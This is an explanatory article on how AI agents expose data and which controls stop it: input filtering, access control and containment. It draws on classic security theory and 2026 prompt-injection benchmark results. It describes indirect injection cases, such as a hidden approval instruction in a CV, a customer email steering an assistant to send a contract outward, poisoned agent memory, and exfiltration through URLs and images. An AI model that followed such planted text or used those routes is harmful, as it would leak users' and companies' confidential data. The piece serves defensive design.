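# Input filtering, access control and containment: which layer stops which data exposure in AI systems

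## What data exposure means in an AI system, and three places to stop it

Data exposure means that data reaches a person or system with no right to it, through an attack, a fault or misuse. The first chatbots used a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time) to answer users' questions, and the main worry was that an answer might repeat private text from the training data. A company could check for leaks in one place, the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research, that this single checkpoint no longer exists once a model works with live data. Such a system reads from several stores at once, passes sensitive material through intermediate steps, keeps memories between sessions and often has wider permissions than any one task needs.

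The systems they have in mind are agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop to reach a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. A tool is an ordinary program with a name and a fixed set of arguments, such as one that searches a mailbox. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires an agent to keep state across turns and form plans. Governments now treat agents as a separate security subject. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agents.

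Three layers of control can help prevent an agent from exposing data. Input filtering checks content before the model or another program acts on it. Data-access control works outside the model and determines which data a given identity may read. Containment also works outside the model and limits the files, processes, credentials and network addresses that a running agent can reach.

### One request, step by step

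A company of a few hundred people might give its staff an assistant that reads the mail of whoever is using it, searches a document store shared by the whole company, and fetches pages from the web. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a similar product. According to Microsoft, it adds relevant material from the user's emails, chats and documents to the user's prompt (a step Microsoft calls grounding), sends the enlarged prompt to a language model, and returns the answer.

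A sales manager at the company asks the assistant to find the renewal terms a customer emailed last week, compare them with the signed contract, and confirm the customer's address on its website.

The request first reaches a gateway, which controls who may use the assistant. The gateway also establishes the manager's identity, and every later decision about permissions depends on that identity being correct. Input filtering starts here too. Code can reject a message that is too long or in the wrong format, and a classifier can scan the text for signs of an attack.

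Next the runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. In the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the runtime gathers standing instructions, session history, stored memories and tool descriptions, and adds the user's message. Many assistants also add passages from documents, a technique called retrieval. Software turns every passage in the store into a list of numbers (an embedding) representing its meaning, does the same with the query, and copies the nearest passages into the context. Data-access control belongs here, because the search should cover only passages the sales manager may open. Once a passage is in the context, an access rule can no longer keep it from the model.

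The model then picks a tool, such as the mailbox search. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Ordinary code can therefore inspect the request and refuse it before the operation runs. Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a model may propose a database query, but a format check and a policy engine should decide whether the query runs.

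When the tool runs, it uses some identity. The mailbox search might run with the sales manager's own permissions or with a service account that can open every mailbox in the company. The manager would notice no difference in normal use, but the mail server applies data-access control to whichever identity the tool uses, so it would release anybody's mail to the service account. Containment also applies while the tool runs, and limits which folders the process can open and which keys it holds.

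The runtime appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This request needs at least three such rounds, one each for the email, the contract and the web page, and each result is new input. Outsiders wrote two of those three texts, so either could contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security writers call the injection indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. A filter that reads only what the sales manager types will miss the customer's email, so input filtering has to check every tool result too.

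The last step is egress, which is any transfer of data out of the system. This includes the answer on the manager's screen and web requests that the manager never sees. To fetch a page, the assistant has to send out an address, and an address can carry data, so a tool for reading the web can also send data out. Containment can act here again with an allowlist, which allows data to go only to listed destinations.

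Data can also escape before the last step. The search query shows what the manager was looking for, and the tool's arguments may contain names or prices. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a logging system or a compromised tool could read all of this even when the final answer contains no sensitive data.

### What belongs to each layer

The phrase "input validation" covers two kinds of input filtering that behave quite differently.

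Syntactic validation applies a fixed rule and accepts only well-formed input. For example, code can check that a field holds a number from zero to ten. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, calls only format checks "syntactic" and calls range checks "semantic". The wider sense of "syntactic" covers both, because both are fixed rules that give the same result every time. MDN advises developers to list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, because a list of allowed values also blocks input the developer didn't anticipate.

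The best-known fixed rule in this field deals with SQL injection. For decades, attackers have typed fragments of SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, hoping the database would execute them. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. David C explains that the engine can then never interpret the text as an instruction. MDN cautions that generic validation, which only checks that a field looks right, is a useful first defence against such attacks but should not be the main one, because the right defence depends on where the input will end up.

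Detection is a probabilistic judgement that content is malicious or sensitive, such as a classifier's estimate of whether the customer's email contains an attack. Prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. For that reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it may never have a complete fix. He also warns against blocking known bad phrases, which an attacker can endlessly reword. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes detectors as heuristic, meaning that they make a successful attack less likely but can't guarantee that they will stop the next one. A detector that is strict enough will also hold back an innocent email from a customer who happens to write in the imperative.

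The example company's assistant uses both kinds. Syntactic validation can confirm that the mailbox tool received a valid date range, but it can't determine whether a well-formed English paragraph in an email is meant to steer the model.

Data-access control usually ties permissions to roles (sales staff may open contracts), to attributes of the person and the document, or to the stated purpose of a request. The rule can apply to whole documents or to single rows and columns of a database. A rule counts as access control only if it operates outside the model, so an instruction in the context telling the assistant to keep salaries private does not qualify. Pirch and colleagues observe that such security guidance passes only through the model, so later text in the context can override it.

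Containment borrows an idea from operating systems, which protect their files whatever the user does. Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as this kind of untrusted user. The main technique is the sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can access only certain folders and network addresses, and gets passwords or keys only by explicit grant. Sandboxing follows the principle of least privilege, under which each component gets only the access its task requires. The assistant's web tool, for example, gets no access to the mailbox. To prevent exposure, a sandbox must cover every route out. Pirch and colleagues note that an attacker who finds the browser restricted can turn to email or a messaging account if the same limits do not apply there.

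Information-flow control spans these divisions. It labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would move the data where its label forbids. A permission check would let the assistant open the contract for the sales manager but would not track what happened to the text afterward. Information-flow control would label the contract's text, carry the label through each later step, and stop the web tool from sending the text to an outside address.

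### Nine ways for data to get out

Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish what a failure discloses from what causes it, which helps in choosing a control. The example company could lose the same customer list through a manipulated assistant or through a database without a password, and fixing one would not fix the other. The classes below are therefore based on cause.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | At the example company |
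|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | An attacker's text manipulates the model into reading and sending data | A customer's email steers the assistant into sending a contract to an outside address. |
| Over-broad read | The system shows a user data that the user should not see | The salary spreadsheet sits in a folder open to all staff, and the assistant quotes it to the sales manager. |
| Cross-user mix-up | One user's or customer's data appears in another's session | A fault in a cache gives the sales manager a summary of the finance director's mail. |
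| Exposed service | Outsiders can reach a database, log store or interface behind the system without authorisation | The database that stores the assistant's conversations answers anyone on the internet. |
| Code flaw | A conventional software defect lets an attacker run code or read files | A bug in the program that converts uploaded documents gives an attacker control of the server. |
| Reachable secret | Keys or files lie within reach of an agent that does not need them | The key to the company's cloud account sits in a folder that the assistant can open. |
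| User disclosure | A person puts confidential data into an AI service that should not receive it | An employee pastes the customer list into a free public chatbot to tidy it up. |
| Memorised data | The model reproduces private text from its training data | The company trained the model on old support tickets, and it recites a former customer's phone number. |
| Side channel | Timing, packet size or shared caches reveal content without anyone reading a message | Somebody watching the encrypted traffic works out what the sales manager is asking about. |

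Several of these exposures need no attacker. The salary spreadsheet gets out because someone set its permissions carelessly. Microsoft says that Copilot shows users only material they already have permission to view, and it urges customers to keep those permissions in order. By that description, Copilot will also show material that a user was given permission to view by mistake. A filter that looks for malicious text can't prevent this, because there is no malicious text to detect.

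Real incidents often combine classes. For example, a manipulated assistant does more damage if it can also reach a cloud key. For this reason, Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. They also stress that the remedy depends on where the data is, so a defence against memorisation does not help with over-permissive retrieval, and a permission check on retrieved documents does not protect a password written into the assistant's standing instructions.

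### Preventing, limiting and detecting

People say a control "catches" a failure if it does any of three things. It may prevent the exposure, so no data reaches the wrong party. It may limit the exposure, so less data gets out or fewer people are affected. Or it may detect the exposure afterwards, so somebody can respond.

Suppose the customer's email does manipulate the assistant. An allowlist that omits the attacker's address prevents the transfer. If the company has no allowlist but the mailbox tool runs with the sales manager's own permissions, the attacker can get only what the manager could read, which includes the manager's mail but not the finance director's. If both controls are missing, a log of tool calls may help the security team find the transfer two days later.

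The word "detection" can mislead, because a classifier that detects suspicious emails is meant to prevent exposure if it blocks them before the model reads them. It serves only as detection if it just raises an alert. Logs are the more common way to discover an exposure afterwards. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, partly because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. But these logs contain the data they help to protect, so a company that keeps them has one more store to secure.

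### What the evidence can show

Evidence on these controls comes from theory, experiments, incidents and records of known flaws.

A theoretical argument can cover every possible input, including attacks not yet invented, provided the real system meets its assumptions. Parameterised queries offer this kind of guarantee, but it lapses if a programmer forgets to use one. The conclusion also depends on how the argument defines its terms. Chu states as a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another, but Chu's layers are seven parts of an agent's architecture, including memory and tool execution, and do not correspond to the three types of control described above.

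Experiments can measure how often attacks succeed against a given defence. A researcher can run the same attacks against the same agent with one defence switched on at a time, as *Silent Egress* (2026) does with stricter instructions and with network controls. The researcher can then report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. That rate applies only to the attacks tested, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may succeed far more often. Test settings are also narrower than working systems. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that runs an agent across all its data stores under a single privacy policy.

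Disclosed incidents happened in systems in actual use, and a good account of one identifies the control that was missing or broken. Such incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because companies do not disclose every incident and often write the accounts themselves.

Vulnerability records count reported flaws, so the totals depend on how closely people examine the software as well as on its quality. According to Pirch and colleagues, the open-source agent OpenClaw collected more than 100 entries in the public CVE catalogue, five of them critical, within months of its release in November 2025. By May 2026 it was also among the most-starred projects on GitHub, so a great many people may have been looking for bugs in it. The count also doesn't show whether anyone used the flaws to take data. Breach surveys ask organisations about actual losses, but organisations can report only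 the losses they have noticed.

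## What security theory says each layer can guarantee

Computer scientists worked out most of the relevant theory in the 1970s, when customers who did not trust one another often shared a single computer. Their results apply to programs in general, so they also apply to an agent if the company treats the model as an unverified program. Each guarantee depends on conditions that agents often break.

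### Access control decides who may read

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder picture access control as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. This works only if every access to every object goes past a guard, a principle they call complete mediation.

At the example company, complete mediation means checking the sales manager's permissions every time the assistant retrieves a passage. A company can break this rule by accident if its search index keeps a copy of each document's permissions to save time. If the personnel department locks the salary spreadsheet on Tuesday and the index doesn't refresh until Friday, the assistant can quote salaries for three more days. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against remembering the result of an authority check for this reason. They also require a foolproof way to identify the source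 of each request, which a service account shared by all staff can't provide.

Their tutorial also includes least privilege, the principle behind sandboxing. Least privilege mainly limits damage. A web tool with no access to the mailbox can't leak mail however badly it malfunctions, but a tool with mailbox access still can.

A third principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless a rule allows it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because people soon complain when an administrator forgets to grant a permission, but nobody complains when the administrator forgets to prohibit something. The salary spreadsheet in the open folder is an example of the second mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum, since each one is a possible path for data between its users. A company-wide cache of answers is a shared mechanism, and it is likely to cause the cross-user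 mix-up.

### The confused deputy

An access check can work as designed and still let a user do something they aren't authorized to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators gave Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

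Hardy explains why having the compiler inspect the file name, a form of input filtering, fails to fix the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and someone with legitimate access might want to send it to this one. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever the directory gained a sensitive file. He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's permissions, because the compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

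Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, and a user who has no ticket for the billing records can't give it one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*).

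Giving a mailbox tool a company-wide service account repeats Tymshare's mistake, because an outsider can use the account's authority through the assistant. If the tool runs with the sales manager's permissions instead, the customer's email can still steer the assistant into misusing the manager's own contracts, and the mail server and document store will accept the credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised.

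Capabilities worked for the compiler because its programmers wrote separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so each piece could use the right capability. A language model has no separate code for the manager's instructions and the customer's. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but can't remove it. He recommends a rule from an online exchange that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under a strict version of this rule, an assistant that had read the customer's email could no longer search the company's document store, so the sales manager would not get the comparison.

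### What happens after the data is read

Even a correct access decision does not control what a reader does with the information afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the harder goal of controlling that later use, which they call "putting strings on information". In their example, a client gives income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop him from passing them to a mailing-list firm. In 1975 they knew of few computer systems that attempted this, and none that did it completely.

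A year later, Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out mathematically what such a system must enforce. Every object has a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from both. Suppose a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and puts it in object b. The flow is secure only if

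class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

The example company could use sets of labels as its classes. The contract has the label {sales}, the salary spreadsheet has {personnel}, and an outside website has none. Combining two objects combines their labels, and information may flow only to a place that has all the labels the information has. A memo based on both documents would carry {sales, personnel}, and the assistant could not send any of it to the website. Denning shows that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure by itself, so the runtime can check one tool call at a time without predicting the agent's whole plan.

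A program can also reveal a value without copying it, which Denning calls an implicit flow. If the assistant visits a website only when the contract is worth more than a million, the site's owner learns something about the contract from the visit or its absence. The contract's label must therefore apply to the visit too. This rule is severe for a language model, because anything in the context may have influenced any tool call. The cautious policy is to give every output the combined labels of everything in the context. Once the contract was in the context, that policy would block every later web request, including the harmless address check the manager asked for. Developers of working information-flow systems try to recover some of this lost usefulness.

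*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) applies the same mathematics before a program runs. Its procedure can prove that a program's non-confidential results do not depend on its confidential inputs. Because the procedure analyses source code, it suits ordinary software, such as an agent's runtime, much better than a model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

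Denning's rule also depends on people assigning the right labels. If somebody labels the salary spreadsheet as open to all staff, the rule lets the sales manager have it. Her model leaves out covert channels, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared machine.

### Containment covers the channels it mediates

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had already described those channels. He wanted to run an untrusted program on private data and be sure that it could send information only to its caller. He observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence.

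Lampson looked for ways out, and several of them have close equivalents in an agent.

| Route | Lampson's example | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The program keeps the data until its owner next calls it. | The assistant saves a note that it reads in a later session. |
| Storage | The program writes a file that its owner can open. | The assistant saves a summary in a folder that outsiders can open. |
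| Legitimate channel | The program encodes data in the bill for its services. | The assistant puts contract terms into a web address it requests. |
| Covert channel | The program varies the load on the computer, and another program measures it. | The timing and size of encrypted messages give away their subject. |

A program that has no memory and calls no other program can't leak data in any of these ways. Lampson calls this rule total isolation and considers it impractical. An assistant that followed it could not open the mailbox.

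His workable rules allow some contact with other programs. Under transitivity, every program that the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined. A sandbox around the assistant therefore achieves little if the browser it controls runs outside the sandbox. Under masking, the caller determines what goes into each remaining channel. If the sales manager supplies the customer's web address before the assistant reads anything, and the assistant can't alter it, the address can't carry contract text. An allowlist is weaker because it fixes only the destination and lets the agent choose the content. If the list includes a public file-sharing site, an attacker with an account there can collect whatever the agent uploads.

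Containment cannot guarantee anything about a channel that its designers overlooked. Lampson says designers must list every channel and block each one, but he doubts that there is a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels, he mentions the less demanding option of limiting their capacity and accepting a small leak. He also treats the caller as the rightful recipient, so the assistant does not violate confinement in his sense when it shows the salary spreadsheet to the sales manager.

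### Detection remains a guess

Access control and containment rely on identities, files and addresses, which ordinary code can compare exactly, but a prompt injection detector has to predict what a piece of text will make a model do.

David C uses SQL injection to explain why no exact rule is available. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine carries out instructions but only stores or looks up data. He cites a similar fix in ARM processors, which can tag memory by purpose. A language model cannot enforce this distinction because it uses everything in its context in the same way, to predict the next fragment of text. Developers have tried detecting attacks, training models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data, and marking which passages are data. David C sees all three as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

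His argument concerns current models and does not prove that a reliable detector is impossible. The principle of fail-safe defaults gives a separate reason for caution, because a detector lets through everything it does not recognise, so its mistakes, like a forgotten prohibition, go unnoticed.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better still.

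David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can use any tool the model can call, and to constrain those tools with fixed rules. He adds that the task may not suit a language model if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Removing one of three conditions

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This test does not depend on detecting attacks. He lists reported attacks on more than a dozen products, including the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left.

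Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until research makes prompt injection reliably detectable, an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

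An attacker can steal data through an injected instruction only if the attacker's text can reach the model, the model can reach the data, and the data can get out. If any one of these is impossible, the theft fails however the attacker words the text, an assurance that no detector offers.

The sales manager's request appears to need all three properties, because the assistant must read a customer's email, open a contract and visit a website. However, Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. The assistant could first visit the website, using an address the manager supplies, while it has no access to company data. The runtime would then switch off all outside communication for the rest of the session before the assistant opened the email and the contract. The manager would get the answer on screen, and a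 malicious sentence in the email could not make the assistant send the contract to an attacker.

This works only if the company removes the condition completely, which is harder than it sounds:

- **Untrusted content.** Meta suggests limiting an email agent to trustworthy senders, but a trusted colleague may forward a customer's message.
- **Private data.** Meta's example of a web research agent has no access to the user's accounts, but the user's own prompt may contain something confidential.
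- **External communication.** Willison points out that loading an image is enough to carry data out, and so is a link that the user clicks. The answer on the sales manager's screen must therefore contain neither.

Meta applies its rule to each session, so Lampson's requirement that a confined program have no memory matters here. Suppose the assistant reads the customer's email in a session that can't send anything, and saves a note containing the attacker's instruction. A later session that can read contracts and send email then reads the note as the assistant's own memory. Each session appears to satisfy the rule, but together they let the attacker steal the contracts. To prevent this, the company would have to treat stored notes as untrusted whenever untrusted text could have influenced them. Meta acknowledges that human approval can also fail, because users may confirm a warning without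 reading it.

Most of the other failure classes fall outside the rule. When the assistant quotes the salary spreadsheet to the sales manager, no attacker has written anything and no data has left the company. An exposed database, a flaw in a file converter and an employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot all bypass the agent. A model can recite memorised data without access to any private store. Meta warns that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

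### The arithmetic of layers

If every layer has gaps, a system can use several so that one may catch what another misses. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of attacks, get past all three.

Now suppose 5% of attacks pass all three layers for a shared reason. Each layer can still miss 10% of attacks, half for that shared reason and half for reasons of its own. About 5% of attacks then get past all three layers, roughly 50 times the rate if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would show a 10% miss rate in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

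A single fault can defeat several layers. If the gateway wrongly identifies an outsider as the sales manager, the document store and the mail server will both apply the wrong permissions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four open-source agents they examined enforce file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over that code may also get past the file rules. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, so that no single deception is enough, but the benefit depends on keeping the keys separate.

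Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula for two intrusion detectors. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and Q_A its average over all attacks, with the same notation for detector B. The detectors may fail independently on any given attack, but the probability that both miss the next one is

Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

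The covariance is positive when the same attacks tend to be hard for both detectors. Suppose half of all attacks are in English and half in other languages, and detector A misses 1% of the English ones and 19% of the rest, or 10% on average. The share of attacks that both detectors miss depends on which detector the company pairs with A, even if every candidate also misses 10% on average.

| Detector B | Covariance | Attacks that both miss |
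|---|---|---|
| Also weak on other languages | +0.81 points | 1.81% |
| Equally good on all languages | 0 | 1.00% |
| Weak on English instead | −0.81 points | 0.19% |

Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments on software reliability, programs written separately for the same task failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though combining them still improved reliability considerably. For security they recommend "tailored diversity", which means making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. By that reasoning, a company with one injection detector may gain more from an egress allowlist than from a second detector, because the allowlist does not interpret text and so is unaffected by wording that deceives a model.

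A layer that is not on a failure's path cannot lower the system's miss rate for that failure, because its own miss rate there is 100%. However well they work, an injection detector and an egress allowlist will not stop the assistant from showing the salary spreadsheet to the sales manager. If access control misses 10% of such cases, the whole three-layer system misses 10% of them. Natanzi and Tang make a related observation, that defences built for one point in the system rarely compose, and conclude that developers should evaluate privacy across the whole application.

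### What theory leaves open

None of these results shows how often any failure occurs. The 10% and 5% above are assumptions, and Littlewood and Strigini do not claim that their formula can predict how many attacks a real system will miss. They consider it useful for comparing designs and identifying what to measure, particularly the miss rate for each type of attack. Attackers control the mix and can shift toward whatever a detector handles worst, which could make an average from last year's attacks badly wrong.

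Theory also can't establish that a company has built its controls correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all found ways to reach protected data, and that flaws turned up even where the designers had made security a priority. They blamed this partly on the difficulty of proving that no unauthorised access is possible, because a designer has to anticipate every threat and normal use doesn't reveal the ones they missed. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered their principles as ways to make flaws fewer and less serious.

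## Experiments on filtering and validating inputs

Security researchers have studied agents' inputs far more than any other part. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds concerned input weaknesses, mainly prompt injection, and only 4.7% concerned tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes.

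Fixed input rules and probabilistic input filters need different tests. A single counterexample shows that a fixed rule has a bug, so testers look for one. Because a probabilistic filter always has counterexamples, the useful measurement is how often an attacker finds one.

### Fixed rules can close a code flaw

A schema is a description of valid input. The schema for the example company's mailbox search might require a start date, an end date and a number of results between 1 and 20, and allow no other fields. Code checks each tool call against the schema and rejects any that don't match.

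Parameterised queries are fixed rules too, because they always keep outside text, such as a customer's name, separate from the database command.

A path check protects programs that open files by name. Suppose the company's document converter should open only files in its upload folder. A file name can include steps to a parent folder or refer to a shortcut that leads elsewhere, so the check must work out the file's real location before confirming that it is inside the folder. Code that checks the name first can approve a file outside the folder. The check can also fail if another program swaps the file before the converter opens it, so the operating system should enforce the limit when the converter opens the file.

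In each case the programmer can state exactly which inputs are acceptable, and code can check for them without guessing. A parameterised query protects against any number of attempts, because no wording turns the customer's name into a command. If a tester does get through, the cause is a bug, such as a second query built by joining pieces of text, and fixing the bug solves the problem.

These rules check form, so an attack that keeps to the valid form may pass them. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which an agent must use what it reads to decide its next step. In one group of attacks, the agent calls the tool that the user asked for but takes an argument, such as an account number or a file name, from the attacker's text. Two defences that cut unauthorised tool calls almost to zero did little better than no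 defence against these attacks, because the altered call was well formed and used a permitted tool. Similarly, a customer number that the assistant copied from a malicious email would pass the example company's schema.

### Filters and training that lower a rate

No such rule exists for English prose, because a sentence like "please send the signed contract to our new lawyer" may be an attack in one email and an honest request in another. The remaining methods can therefore only estimate whether an input is an attack.

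The simplest method checks text against a pattern list of known bad words and phrases. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted false records in the stored memories of several agents. A keyword filter can reject a bluntly worded record, but it passed neutral wording that had the same effect. Lists of commands that an agent's process may not run have a similar weakness.

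A trained injection classifier learns from examples of ordinary text and known attacks. It scores each new text, and the company blocks any that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent messages. Many classifiers are small language models that add little delay. Wang and colleagues also describe two other kinds of detector. One asks a large model to judge the text, which handles subtler wording but requires another model call. The other examines the agent's internal activity while it reads. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, many Anthropic products inspect tool results and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them.

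Another approach is to mark untrusted text. The runtime puts markers around certain passages, and a standing instruction specifies which text the model should treat as data. A related method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that it comes last in the context. Nothing outside the model enforces either method. Wang and colleagues tested four text-level defences of this general kind on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent remained about as useful and as fast as before, but the defences provided negligible protection.

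Developers can also train the model itself to rank instructions by source. In the usual ranking, the developer's standing instructions outrank the user's, and text from emails or web pages has no authority. Training on examples in which instructions of different ranks conflict makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI generates many of these conflicts with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

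A strict ranking causes trouble when a user legitimately delegates authority. If the sales manager tells the assistant to follow the company's renewal checklist, the assistant has to follow instructions in a document. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed could not support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has just read.

Scanning prompts for personal data and secrets is meant to catch disclosures by users without malicious intent. Code can recognize some data by its form. A payment card number has a limited range of lengths and a final digit computed from the others, and many cloud keys begin with a known prefix. But about one in ten random numbers of the right length will also have a correct final digit, so a scanner that relies on this test will flag some order numbers. Names, salaries and contract terms have no fixed form,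 so finding them takes a trained model. When the scanner finds sensitive data, it can block the prompt, mask the data or warn the employee. It will miss a card number in a photograph unless it can read images, and it may miss a secret that the employee paraphrases.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the example company's assistant reads a million emails, documents and web pages in a year, and 10 of them contain an attack. The company buys a classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent items. On average it will produce

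10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms, and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about 0.94% of the alarms are real (9.5 / 1,009.5). A security team that investigates every alarm will find roughly one attack per 106 investigations, and it may stop looking carefully long before it finds one. If the classifier blocks items instead of raising alarms, it withholds about 1,000 innocent items. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

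Small tests can't establish that a filter's false-positive rate is low enough for use at large scale. Karamchandani and colleagues built a layered defence against their own memory attack and observed no false positives in 326 benign records. If the true rate were 0.9%, a test of that size would still show no false positives about one time in twenty, yet a million benign items would produce 9,000 false alarms. The defence cut the attack's success rate to as low as 0%, but they left testing it against an attacker with full knowledge of it to future work.

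### Injection rates in 2026

The strongest current case for detection and training rests largely on tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan worked with model developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US to turn competition entries into a benchmark for indirect injection. According to Anthropic, the version it used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and the attackers' goals include taking private data.

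Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for an earlier selection of these attacks. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, the attacks had a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%.

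OpenAI has since improved on that with Astra, its September model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same attacks was 27.0%, seven points higher than in Anthropic's comparison. The choice of attacks evidently affects the rate, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

Google's models have done less well in the available comparisons. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%. These models are older, and the figure does not measure how well Google's separate filters protect its products.

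The developers report even lower attack success rates in their own tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, about an eighteenth of the 3.77% rate against GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer, succeeded 0.01% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. By the same reasoning as for the 326 benign records, that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%.

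Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card Anthropic published in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded.

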